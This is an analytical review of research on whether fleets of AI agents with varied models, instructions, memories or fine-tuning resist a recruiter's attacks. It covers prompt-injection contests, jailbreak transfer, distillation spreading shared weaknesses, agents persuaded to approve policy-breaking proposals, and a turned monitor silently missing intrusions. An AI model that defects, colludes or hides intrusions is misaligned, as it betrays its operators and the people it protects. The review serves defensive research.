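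Results from public contests in which people attack AI agents show a clearer pattern. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), attacks that beat robust models usually beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

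If pitches behave the same way, a second model that is clearly weaker than the first adds little protection, because a pitch that turns the first will probably turn the second too. The pattern also limits what a recruiter can learn from practising on a weak model with published weights. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, but on none of the closed models. They selected these attacks for failing on the closed models, so the number doesn't measure how common such failures are.

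The contest may overstate transfer, as its organisers acknowledge, because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. As in Anthropic's tests, they were also only trying to get each agent to take one harmful action.

### How many attacks it takes to break a pool

A transfer rate describes one attack at a time, but a recruiter can prepare several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask how many different attacks an attacker needs to break a given share of a pool of models. Their measure, Systemic Adversarial Robustness, is

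*k* / *M*,

where *M* is the number of models in the pool and *k* is the smallest number of attacks that together break the chosen share. Each model has to be broken only once. If no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, the score is 1.

Take a pool of six models, A to F, and a recruiter with three pitches.

| Pitch | Models it turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E |
| 3 | C, D, F |

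Pitch 1 is enough to turn half the pool, so the score for half is 1/6, or 0.17. Turning all six models takes pitches 2 and 3, so the score for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. If each pitch turned only one model, the recruiter would need six pitches to turn them all, and the score would be 1. If one pitch turned all six, the score would be 0.17 for any share of the pool.

As with copies of one model, an average success rate can miss whether the same pitch works on many models. If six pitches are each tried on six models, the average is one in six whether each pitch turns a different model or one pitch turns all six and the others turn none. The score also assumes an attacker who picks the best attacks, so it fits a recruiter better than a correlation measured over random pitches does.

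Nobody can list every possible attack on a real model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the score by looking for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. In the example above, this method would start with pitch 1 and then need both of the others, for a score of 0.5 instead of 0.33. The estimate can therefore be too high but not too low, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer attacks than estimated.

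They first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits, in three pools of 20. In the least varied pool, the programs differed only in the random numbers they started from. In the next, they also differed in training data and methods, and in the most varied pool they differed in design as well. The attacker could change each image slightly. The most varied pool scored clearly higher than the other two, and its score stayed higher when the attacker could make larger changes.

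The team then trained the 20 most varied programs further on 240,000 images of digits labelled by one teacher network, a method called distillation. Afterwards, an attacker needed far fewer attacks to break 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before. This is the study's best evidence that sharing a teacher gives models the same weaknesses, because the programs had become more alike without becoming noticeably weaker.

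For language models, the researchers used two pools. One had eight open models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model from Meta. They trained each pool on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.6. The attacks were computer-optimised strings added to harmful requests. The table gives the average number of attacks needed per request.

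| Pool and share broken | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Six models, all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Attacks carried over only partly among the eight original models. Each attack accounted for about 1.5 of them on average, and about 2.1 after both rounds of distillation. In the six-model pool, the average rose from 1.8 to 3.5, with nearly all of the increase in the second round. DeepSeek-R1 had the larger effect on one pool and Claude on the other, so the results don't suggest that either teacher is generally worse.

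These models may have become weaker as well as more alike. If no attack can break one of the models, the score for breaking the whole pool is 1, so further training that makes that model easier to break lowers the average even if the other models don't share its weaknesses. In a separate pool of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0% during distillation, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. That suggests shared weaknesses grew too, but some of the fall could have happened because individual models became weaker. Comparing each pool with one in which every model had learned from a different teacher would have separated the two effects, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared each pool with an earlier version of itself. They also list the six starting models as not safety-aligned, so those models had little resistance to lose.

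The experiment also differs a lot from a fleet of defender AIs in other ways. The models were small and open, and the attacker could read their weights. The researchers made each model always give the same response to the same text, whereas a real agent's responses usually vary because they are sampled. An optimised string is also very different from an argument. The team tested an attack that rewrites each request in ordinary prose and reports the same trend. But this is weak support, because the published comparison covers 25 requests before distillation and 22 after, and the attacks were selected separately for each.

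### Why separate models grow alike

Distillation adjusts a student model's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. Developers usually use it to teach the student a skill, such as solving mathematics problems. But the student may also learn to treat messages as similar when the teacher does, which would make a message that misleads the teacher more likely to mislead the student.

Angell and colleagues tested this idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and collected ten responses to each. To measure the internal similarity of two models, they fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked whether the two grouped the same prompts together. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the highly similar models. Some dissimilar models also shared weaknesses, so internal differences don't guarantee safety.

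The researchers then distilled models across families, for example from a Llama model into a Qwen model, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. After distillation, the student was internally more similar to its teacher, and jailbreaks developed on the student worked better on the teacher. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks, so filtering out every dangerous example would not have prevented the effect.

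This weakens the protection a developer gets from keeping its weights secret. A recruiter who can't download a defender's model may still be able to practise on a student of it, and the student's weaknesses will resemble the defender's more than an ordinary open model's would. The gain in transfer came from experiments on models with at most 27 billion weights, so it may differ for the largest systems.

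Distillation can also accidentally undermine a mixed fleet. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that volunteers had trained models from five developers on text attributed to Claude. An operator who buys one Qwen-based agent and one Llama-based agent may get two models distilled from the same teacher.

Models can also converge without a teacher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasts by language models, suggests three possible causes: large developers all train on much of the public internet, they use similar designs, and they all reward answers that human raters find helpful. The last cause could matter most for defender AIs, since a pitch may work by making betrayal look helpful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence for it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.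 They found that capable models' mistakes converge more strongly when the models are trained to follow instructions. They also thought that changing the basic design might not be enough to make models differ.

An operator can't rely on developers' names to tell which models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public explanation.

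### Shared mistakes on exams

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
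| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 on the first. These effects are small compared with how much models agree in general. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures.

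Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since many exam questions include one tempting wrong answer that people would often choose too. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question. That rate matters more for defender AIs, because an agent turned by a pitch has failed however it explains itself.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. They then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Much of the agreement may have been sound judgement about weak candidates, but the simulation shows that an organisation may get little variety by picking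 another model at random.

Goel and colleagues measured shared failure more directly, with a score that allows for models agreeing by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the simplest version of the score, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the score is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. When the models are equally accurate, the score equals the correlation *r* used earlier for agents. Goel and colleagues refined the score to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

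They applied the refined score to 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Better models made more similar mistakes, so an operator who wants several strong models would be choosing from those most likely to fail together.

Part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys. Very good models get few questions wrong, and if the key is wrong on some of those, the models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Faulty grading produced nearly all the supposed shared failures in Chen's mathematics test. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes on harder questions were only slightly more alike, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

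In their other main result, nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model, for example, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, though the Llama model was more accurate. Anderson's advice to run monitors on another model family is therefore sensible but may not be enough. An operator should also check that the monitor catches the mistakes the defenders make.

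Models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated even when the models aren't similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the outcome is the same for every model, it raises the correlation by itself. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would correlate at 0.75. The models' forecasts were surely better than random, but the published correlations don't show how much they had in common.

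Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether an operator can tell in advance which models will fail together. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them with a file-compression program. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together saves space. The distance between texts *x* and *y* is

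(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)},

where *C* is the length after compression. If each text shrinks to 100 bytes and the two together shrink to 150, the distance is 0.5. The researchers then scrambled the characters in each text and measured again, so that they could remove the part of the distance that came merely from using different characters.

They compared the result with how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they allowed for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer failures. After allowing for ability and differences in meaning, the average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clear by itself on only four.

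A correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The contrast between extremes is larger. On a scale where 0 means chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. Even the second group failed together more often than chance. Shared failure barely changed with differences in what the answers meant (0.141 and 0.139), so two models can seem to disagree and still share their failures.

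An operator could use this test to choose between candidate models without seeing their weights. But nobody has assembled a fleet this way and shown that it fails less. Tieman and Markou call their evidence pairwise and observational.

### From wrong answers to persuasion

Shared exam mistakes are only a rough guide to shared susceptibility to a pitch, because a model that fails an exam question usually lacks some knowledge or reasons badly, while a defender AI that turns may know whom it is supposed to protect. They are still a reason not to assume that models from different developers will respond to a pitch independently, since the training that gives models the same false beliefs could also give them the same ideas about whom to trust.

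Experiments on persuasion suggest that models give way more easily on facts than on safety. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether nine models could be talked out of their answers over three turns. GPT-4o, the best of them, kept its correct answer in only 27.32% of cases on general knowledge questions, but it resisted better on questions about safety. If that difference holds for newer models, a pitch that misleads a defender about the situation could be more dangerous than one that openly asks it to change sides.

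The models also differed a good deal in how hard they were to persuade. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) had four models try to convince one another of false statements. The best persuader succeeded only slightly more than 50% of the time, and did best against itself and one other model. GPT-4o was much harder to persuade than the others. All the persuaders had less success when the researchers reworded the question afterwards, which suggests that many of the listeners had not fully accepted the false statement.

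Those models are old, which matters because earlier work cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, were harder to persuade. Even so, many models may share some weaknesses. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that agents often treat a longer message as more convincing even when its content is weak.

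The best recent evidence comes from *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which models from several developers tried to influence Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. In three of the tests, the target reviewed a proposal that broke a written policy, and the persuader had up to four messages to win approval. This is close to the work of a defender AI. Approvals rose by about 19 percentage points on average when the persuader was told to argue its case, 31 when it was told to deceive, and 6 when it was told to threaten. Some of the increase came from the extra chances to win approval, because the comparison runs ended at the target's first decision.

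These arguments worked better than Check Point's scripted ones, which made an agent more obedient to its rule. This may be because Smith's persuaders could answer the target's objections. The persuaders also made false claims in 57% of the conversations that were supposed to rely on honest persuasion, but the effect was about as large, at 18 points, when the researchers left those conversations out.

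Persuasion clearly raised approvals in 29 of the 50 combinations of persuader, target and test that Smith and colleagues could assess, and clearly lowered them in one. Models from different developers can all be persuaded, but to different degrees. The difference was clearest when two agents negotiated a meeting time. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, trying to persuade left the persuader worse off in five of six pairings, mostly because Claude offered a compromise and the persuader held out until there was no deal. Against the other two targets, persuasion helped in seven of 12 pairings. A recruiter could not have predicted how one of these models would respond from how another did.

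None of this measures how often a pitch that works on one model also works on another. In Smith's tests, every conversation was new and the persuader could adapt to its target, so two targets may have been persuaded for different reasons.

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test that measures how often a persuasive message that turned one model also works, unchanged, on other developers' models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) comes closest. It replayed whole attack conversations on models other than the one they were built on and found no notable drop in success. Those conversations were designed to elicit harmful answers rather than a change of sides, and they included the first model's replies, which may have made the next model more likely to comply.

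An operator who intercepts a working pitch could run the missing test by sending the same text to each alternative model. This would not show how those models would respond to a version the recruiter had adapted to them.

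## Which differences between agents matter

An operator can make defender AIs differ by adding models from other developers or by giving copies of a single model different instructions, memories or further training. Most ways of varying a single model cost less than adding a second one, but they help only if they change how agents respond to the same pitch.

Suppose a pitch always works on agents with one set of instructions and never works on agents with another. If the operator picks one set at random for all 1,000 agents, the pitch has an even chance of turning the whole fleet. If the operator instead gives each set to half the agents, the pitch turns exactly 500. The average loss is 500 either way, but this pitch can't turn every agent in the mixed fleet.

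Eckhardt and Lee's algebra also applies to one pitch and varying instructions. Let *q* be the chance that the pitch turns an agent with a given set of instructions. The chance that two given agents both turn is lower by Var(*q*), which is 1/4 in the example, when each agent gets its own randomly chosen set than when all agents share one. If the pitch works equally well with every set, the variance is zero and varying the instructions gives no protection, however different they look. The same is true of memory, training and anything else an operator can vary. A recruiter who can practise will look for pitches with a high *q* for every variant.

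### Secrets in computer memory

The memory scrambling in Windows Vista gives identical programs a secret difference, an idea that dates back at least to the 1990s. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued that computers were far more alike than they needed to be. Programming languages leave many details open, such as where a program keeps its data in memory, but manufacturers settled these details the same way on every machine. The researchers proposed randomizing them, so that an attacker would have to rework an attack for each machine. They expected that only sites with valuable information would be worth that effort. Attackers would probably also consider it worthwhile for defender AIs that guard a country's power supply.

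Forrest and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more text than it has reserved room for. The excess overwrites a nearby address that determines which instructions the program runs next. To do this reliably, the attacker must know how far away that address is. The researchers modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, to add a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding to larger blocks of memory. This stopped an attack on a Linux printing program and had a negligible effect on speed. They compared the padding to an automatically generated secret that an attacker needs to know but a properly working program does not.

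The padding came in steps of 8 bytes, so each block had only eight possible amounts. Later systems randomised the positions of whole regions of memory (address-space randomisation). Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that this still gave too little randomness on the 32-bit computers of the time. They attacked a copy of the Apache web server to which they had added a buffer overflow. A protection system called PaX had placed the code they needed at one of 65,536 positions (16 bits of randomness). Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, and the server started another with the same layout. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

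With *N* possible positions, an attacker needs about *N*/2 guesses on average if the layout stays the same, and *N* if the server chooses a new layout after every guess. Constant reshuffling therefore only doubles the work, as would adding one bit of randomness. Adding many bits helps much more. At the speed of the Apache attack, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years. Shacham and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was moving to 64-bit computers, which have room for more randomness. But PaX had also randomised another region of memory by 24 bits, and this did nothing to stop their attack because it didn't depend on that region's location.

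The comparison with defender AIs holds when a pitch depends on a secret that differs from copy to copy. For example, an operator could give each agent its own long random code and tell it to obey only orders that include that code. A recruiter posing as the operator would then need a different code for every agent.

The comparison fails when the pitch is an argument because, as Schneider told the Air Force, scrambling can't stop attacks that exploit what a message means. Forrest and colleagues had conceded that randomisation could not close holes "within the box", meaning those in a program that does only what its language specifies. Persuasion is a hole of this kind. A recruiter also has more room for error, because a pitch written for one configuration may work on many similar ones, while a buffer overflow aimed at the wrong address usually fails completely.

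### Sampling and instructions

Random sampling is the easiest difference to get, because most agents already have it. It changes which copies turn on a given attempt but gives no copy lasting protection, so a recruiter can try again. In one small test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an attack message sent once got no secrets out of a group of agents in five trials. When the researchers repeated it up to 15 times, it succeeded in three of five trials. Some of those successes may have come from the cumulative effect of the messages rather than from luck.

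An operator can increase the randomness by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, but this can backfire. If a single token decided whether an agent turned, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would lower a strong pitch's success rate from 98% to about 93%, but raise a weak pitch's success rate from 1% to about 4.5%.

Different instructions or personas change what the agent has read before the pitch arrives. The same paper has a little evidence on whether this helps. Its researchers tried three attack messages on three agents labelled Banned-Word, Role-Play and No-Numbers, apparently after their instructions. One message had the highest success rate against the first two (40% and 33%) and tied for the highest against the third (13%). The instructions seem to have affected how often attacks worked more than which attack worked best. A recruiter could therefore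 have practised on one agent to find a good message for the others, though the samples were too small to show a general pattern.

The evidence is better on how sampling and personas affect what models write. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had several models review 742 books up to ten times each and compared the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. An automatic classifier marked each review as positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were, on average, more than 95% positive.

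| Reviewer | Plain request | Request to write as a named person |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% | not applicable |
| Llama-2-chat | 82.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97.6% |

Personas made a noticeable difference to Llama-2-chat but hardly any to the two OpenAI models. Raising the temperature did not close the gap either, and it made the writing less readable. At the most random setting in one set of tests, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews passed a check for readable text, and only 39% passed when personas were used.

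Those models are long out of date, but the more lasting problem is that the study measured their output, not how they respond to attack. Two agents can write very differently and still be turned by the same pitch. One might file terse reports and the other chatty ones, but if both obey any message that seems to come from the head of security, a forged message will turn both. Similar writing also doesn't prove that two agents share a weakness. Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was weak.

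Uniform output can be desirable. Wu and colleagues found that models' solutions to programming problems were less varied than people's but more than twice as likely to be correct. An operator would be happy with a fleet in which every agent refused every pitch in the same words. The aim is to stop agents from failing together, and variety alone does not achieve that.

### Memory and the handling of messages

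What an agent has read can strongly affect its behavior. In Check Point's experiment, the same model broke a rule in 9% to 98% of runs, depending on its teammates' messages. Giving agents separate memories should therefore make their responses differ more than giving them different personas does. But the recruiter can also influence what they read, for instance through a security bulletin they all check.

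Separate information is most useful when a pitch relies on a claim that an agent can check. Suppose a recruiter claims that intruders have taken over a power company's control room and asks the defenders to open an emergency connection. An agent with its own line to the control room can find out that this is false. If the recruiter has altered a database that ten agents all rely on, none of them can discover the lie by consulting it. The recruiter can also avoid checkable claims, for instance by arguing that the operator's goals are wrong.

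Agents lose some of this protection if they trust what other agents tell them. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) cites a study in which 17 of 18 models (94.4%) gave way to a direct attack, and the remaining model gave way when the attack came from another agent. The second result is limited evidence because it comes from only one model.

Operators can also randomise how software presents outside messages to the agent. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a method that puts each message between two markers, picked at random from a prepared set, and tells the agent to treat everything between them as outside input. The method also picks the agent's instructions at random from a set. An attacker who doesn't know the markers can't easily fake the end of the outside message and pass off the next lines as the operator's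 instructions.

The prepared set had 84 pairs of markers, which is only about 6.4 bits of randomness, and an attacker who saw one pair could reuse it. Dorzhiev and Liu therefore created a new pair for every message, with 96 bits in each marker. They tested one disguised attack 100 times with each version.

| Model | Attack succeeded with markers from the set | Attack succeeded with new markers |
|---|---|---|
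| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 38% |

The improvement on Llama was large, but the difference on DeepSeek could be due to chance. Secrecy can't explain the improvement, because the attack text was fixed and never used a marker. Perhaps the new markers were easier for Llama to recognise. The attack still worked 38% of the time on both models, even though nobody could have guessed the markers, so much of its success did not depend on knowing them.

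Secrecy did matter in another test, in which an attack got Llama to reveal a marker from the prepared set 47% of the time but never a new one. Yet when a message asked Llama to repeat its markers, it always did, whether they were prepared or new. New markers limit the damage because a revealed one is useless for the next message. None of the attackers in these tests could adapt. A recruiter could also write a pitch that openly comes from outside. Markers can show an agent where a message came from, but they don't help it judge whether the argument is sound.

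In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed a software security method that uses differences between programs without keeping them secret. It runs several variants of a program on the same input and watches for any difference in their behaviour, so an attacker needs a single input that compromises every variant. An operator could similarly show each message to two agents with different configurations and block any action on which they disagree. If a pitch has a 90% chance of turning one agent and an independent 10% chance of turning the other, it turns both 9% of the time and only one of them, causing a disagreement, 82% of the time. However, language models often disagree for reasons unrelated to an attack, so the operator would have to investigate many false alarms.

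### Different weights

Separate fine-tuning, which means training copies of a model further on different material so that their weights differ, can change their output a lot. Wu and colleagues compared three versions of one Llama model. The original gave overwhelmingly positive reviews to 5.9% of books, a version trained on example conversations to 44.7%, and one trained with human feedback to 82.1%. Training changed the reviews much more than personas did.

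Weaknesses seem to survive fine-tuning better than writing habits do. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Zhe and colleagues (2025) developed jailbreaks on several public models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked best on versions of the model they were developed on, even though the simulated attacker had no access to those versions. The researchers could also use the public model's internal activity to predict fairly simply which jailbreaks would carry over. This suggests the weakness was there before fine-tuning.

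If an operator fine-tunes a public model separately for every power company, a recruiter can practise on the original. The recruiter can also fine-tune some versions of it and keep only the pitches that work on all of them. Fine-tuning might help more if each version learned to resist a different kind of manipulation, but the models in this study were fine-tuned for particular tasks, so the study doesn't test this.

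Splitting up the training material also has drawbacks. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, trained 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model on separate shares of the same text, then repeatedly retrained them on their combined output. A single model predicted real text best for the first few rounds, because each model in a group had less to learn from, but over ten rounds a group of four did best. This is good evidence that variety can slow the decline of models that learn from their own output, but the study involved no attacks. An operator who splits a limited collection of known pitches among several models could leave each of them less prepared.

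Agents built on different base models differ in nearly all their weights, and in what they learned before anyone trained them for the task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' results with digit classifiers suggest that mixing designs helps, though the contest results for language models are less encouraging. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that when agents on different models share a blind spot, their agreement can look like confirmation. A recruiter can respond to a mixed fleet by practising on several public models, or by sending a separate pitch for each model in the fleet.

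### A check outside the models

Operators can also add a safeguard that a pitch to an agent can't affect. An ordinary program could block any payment above a limit, or operators could require a human to approve every change to the alarm system. The pitch may still turn the agent, but the agent can't carry out the forbidden action alone.

Roughly, a system called CaMeL uses ordinary program code to track which data came from outside and block actions that such data should not influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested it with 949 prompt injection tasks per model. Attacks on groups of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. All the remaining successes involved data that had lost its origin label when one agent passed it to another. A version that kept the labels between agents stopped every attack. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*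 (2026), four changes to the design of a six-agent system produced a proportionally smaller improvement, reducing the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

These are the largest reductions from any measure considered here, but the recruiter can change the request. A rule that forbids certain actions does little against an agent that keeps quiet. A turned network monitor could let an intruder in by failing to report it, which might look exactly like an honest miss. The operator could occasionally stage harmless intrusions to see which agents report them. The checking program can also become a monoculture, since one mistake in a program that guards every company would expose them all. A recruiter who needs human approval could try to deceive or recruit the approver, but would have to do so one person at a time.

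The table ranks the differences by how much they would probably help against a recruiter who can practise and adapt.

| Difference | When it helps | Probable value |
|---|---|---|
| Check outside the models | The pitch leads to an action that a rule or person can block | High |
| Different base model | The pitch relies on a weakness of one model | Moderate |
| Separate information | The pitch relies on a claim that some agents can check | Moderate against deception, low otherwise |
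| Separate fine-tuning | The pitch relies on something that fine-tuning changed | Low to moderate |
| Different instructions | The pitch relies on a gap in one set of instructions | Low |
| Randomised handling of messages | The pitch has to imitate the operator's format | High against forgery, very low against arguments |
| Random sampling | The recruiter gets only one attempt | Very low |

The positions of the top and bottom rows are fairly certain. The order of the rows between them is mostly guesswork, because the evidence comes from experiments with different models and attacks, and few of those experiments measured whether the same message worked on several agents.

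### A test that could settle the order

An experiment could compare these measures. A tester would build a fleet of 20 identical agents, then other fleets that each differ from it in only one respect. One would have 20 sets of instructions, another 20 separate memories, and another 20 fine-tuned versions of the model. Building a fleet with 20 suitable base models might be impractical, so the tester could use four and compare that fleet with ones that have four sets of instructions, four memories, or four fine-tuned versions.

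Every fleet would receive the same 50 pitches, none of which the tester had used to write instructions or train the agents. Each pitch could ask for a harmless stand-in for betrayal, such as opening a marked file. The tester would send each pitch to ten fresh copies of each agent, to distinguish lasting differences between agents from luck. This would take 10,000 runs for a fleet of 20.

The tester would also have to report the agents' average robustness. Otherwise, varied instructions might seem to help only because some were stricter than the original set. An operator could get that benefit more simply by giving every agent the strictest set.

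An attacker would then get the same number of practice attempts against each type of fleet. The practice agents would have to be different from the real ones but produced by the same process. If the fleet has 20 sets of instructions, the attacker would practise on 20 others. If the fleet has several base models, the attacker would practise on models outside the fleet. The attacker would then send one pitch to every real agent, and the tester would count how many turned.

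Suppose the 50 fixed pitches turn 20% of a fleet with varied instructions and 25% of a fleet with four base models, but the attacker's best pitch turns 85% of the first and 50% of the second. Varied instructions would look better in the fixed test but be much worse against the attacker's best pitch, which is what the operator fears. Checks outside the models can stop the harm even if the agent has been turned, so to test them, the tester should count how often the harm occurs and include tasks in which a turned agent can do harm just by staying silent.

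## How many different models a fleet would need

The number of models a fleet needs depends on how many agents a recruiter has to turn to defeat the fleet. Turning one agent is enough if every agent can reach the same secret, because any of them can leak it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II, an attack that hides instructions in an email. Any AI assistant that processes the email leaks data and forwards the instructions to the next assistant.

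A majority vote fails only when most of the voters fail. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models vote on whether a software package is relevant to cryptography, so a recruiter who wanted to keep a package from being identified as relevant would have to turn three of them.

If a single alarm can stop the attack, the recruiter has to turn every agent. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of two pressure sensors, where high pressure goes unnoticed only if both fail. The same applies to several defender AIs watching the same control room if each can raise the alarm alone.

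Suppose a pitch has a 10% chance of turning each model family, and the operator divides the fleet equally between families. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the pitch turns either all of a family's copies or none. These inputs, and the variations in the last two rows, are illustrative.

| Fleet | At least one family turns | Most of the fleet turns | Whole fleet turns |
|---|---|---|---|
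| One family | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent families | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three families with some shared weaknesses | 22.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Three independent families, one of which turns 30% of the time | 43.3% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

In the second row, all three families resist with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so at least one turns 27.1% of the time. Exactly two turn 2.7% of the time and all three turn 0.1% of the time, so most of the fleet turns 2.8% of the time.

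A fleet built from three model families is nearly three times as likely as one built from a single family to give away a shared secret, so critics of diversity are right that an operator guarding a secret should use only the model that is hardest to turn. If the recruiter needs to turn most of the fleet, using three families reduces the risk by nearly three-quarters. Even if the third family is much easier to turn than the others, that risk is still lower than with one family, provided that the families are independent.

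A fleet split evenly between two independent families would lose more than half its copies only 1% of the time, which is less often than with three families. But 18% of the time it would lose exactly half, so two families are the better choice only if the fleet can still do its job at half strength.

A successful pitch would probably not turn every copy in a family. If it turned only 60% of them, a fleet of 1,000 agents from one family would still have a 10% chance of losing 600. With three families, the recruiter would get about 400 agents if the pitch worked on two families, and would need it to work on all three to get more than half the fleet. The chance of losing a majority would then be 0.1%, compared with 2.8% if whole families turned. Assuming that whole families turn therefore understates the benefit of diversity for tasks that depend on a majority.

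### Failures with a common cause

The third row of the table uses a method from reliability engineering, where a common-cause failure means that several parts fail for the same reason. Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a part failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss high pressure because solids have plugged their shared opening, or because someone calibrated both wrongly.

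Typical coupling factors include the same design, software, procedures, maintenance staff and surroundings. Defender AIs from different developers could still share several of these. One employee may have written all their instructions, they may read the same security bulletin, or their developers may have distilled them from the same teacher model.

The beta factor is the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, states the model's main simplification, which is that every part in the group fails when the common cause occurs. The table uses a beta factor of 0.3. Each family turns in response to 10% of pitches, so 3% of pitches turn every family. Each of the other 97% has a 7.2% chance of turning any given family, independently of the other families, which keeps each family's total at 10%.

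If *p* is the chance that a family turns, *b* the beta factor and *n* the number of families, the chance that the whole fleet turns is

*bp* + (1 − *bp*)*q*ⁿ, where *q* = *p*(1 − *b*) / (1 − *bp*).

More families make the second term smaller but have no effect on the first.

| Number of families | Whole fleet turns, independent families | Whole fleet turns, beta factor 0.3 | At least one family turns, beta factor 0.3 |
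|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% | 22.5% |
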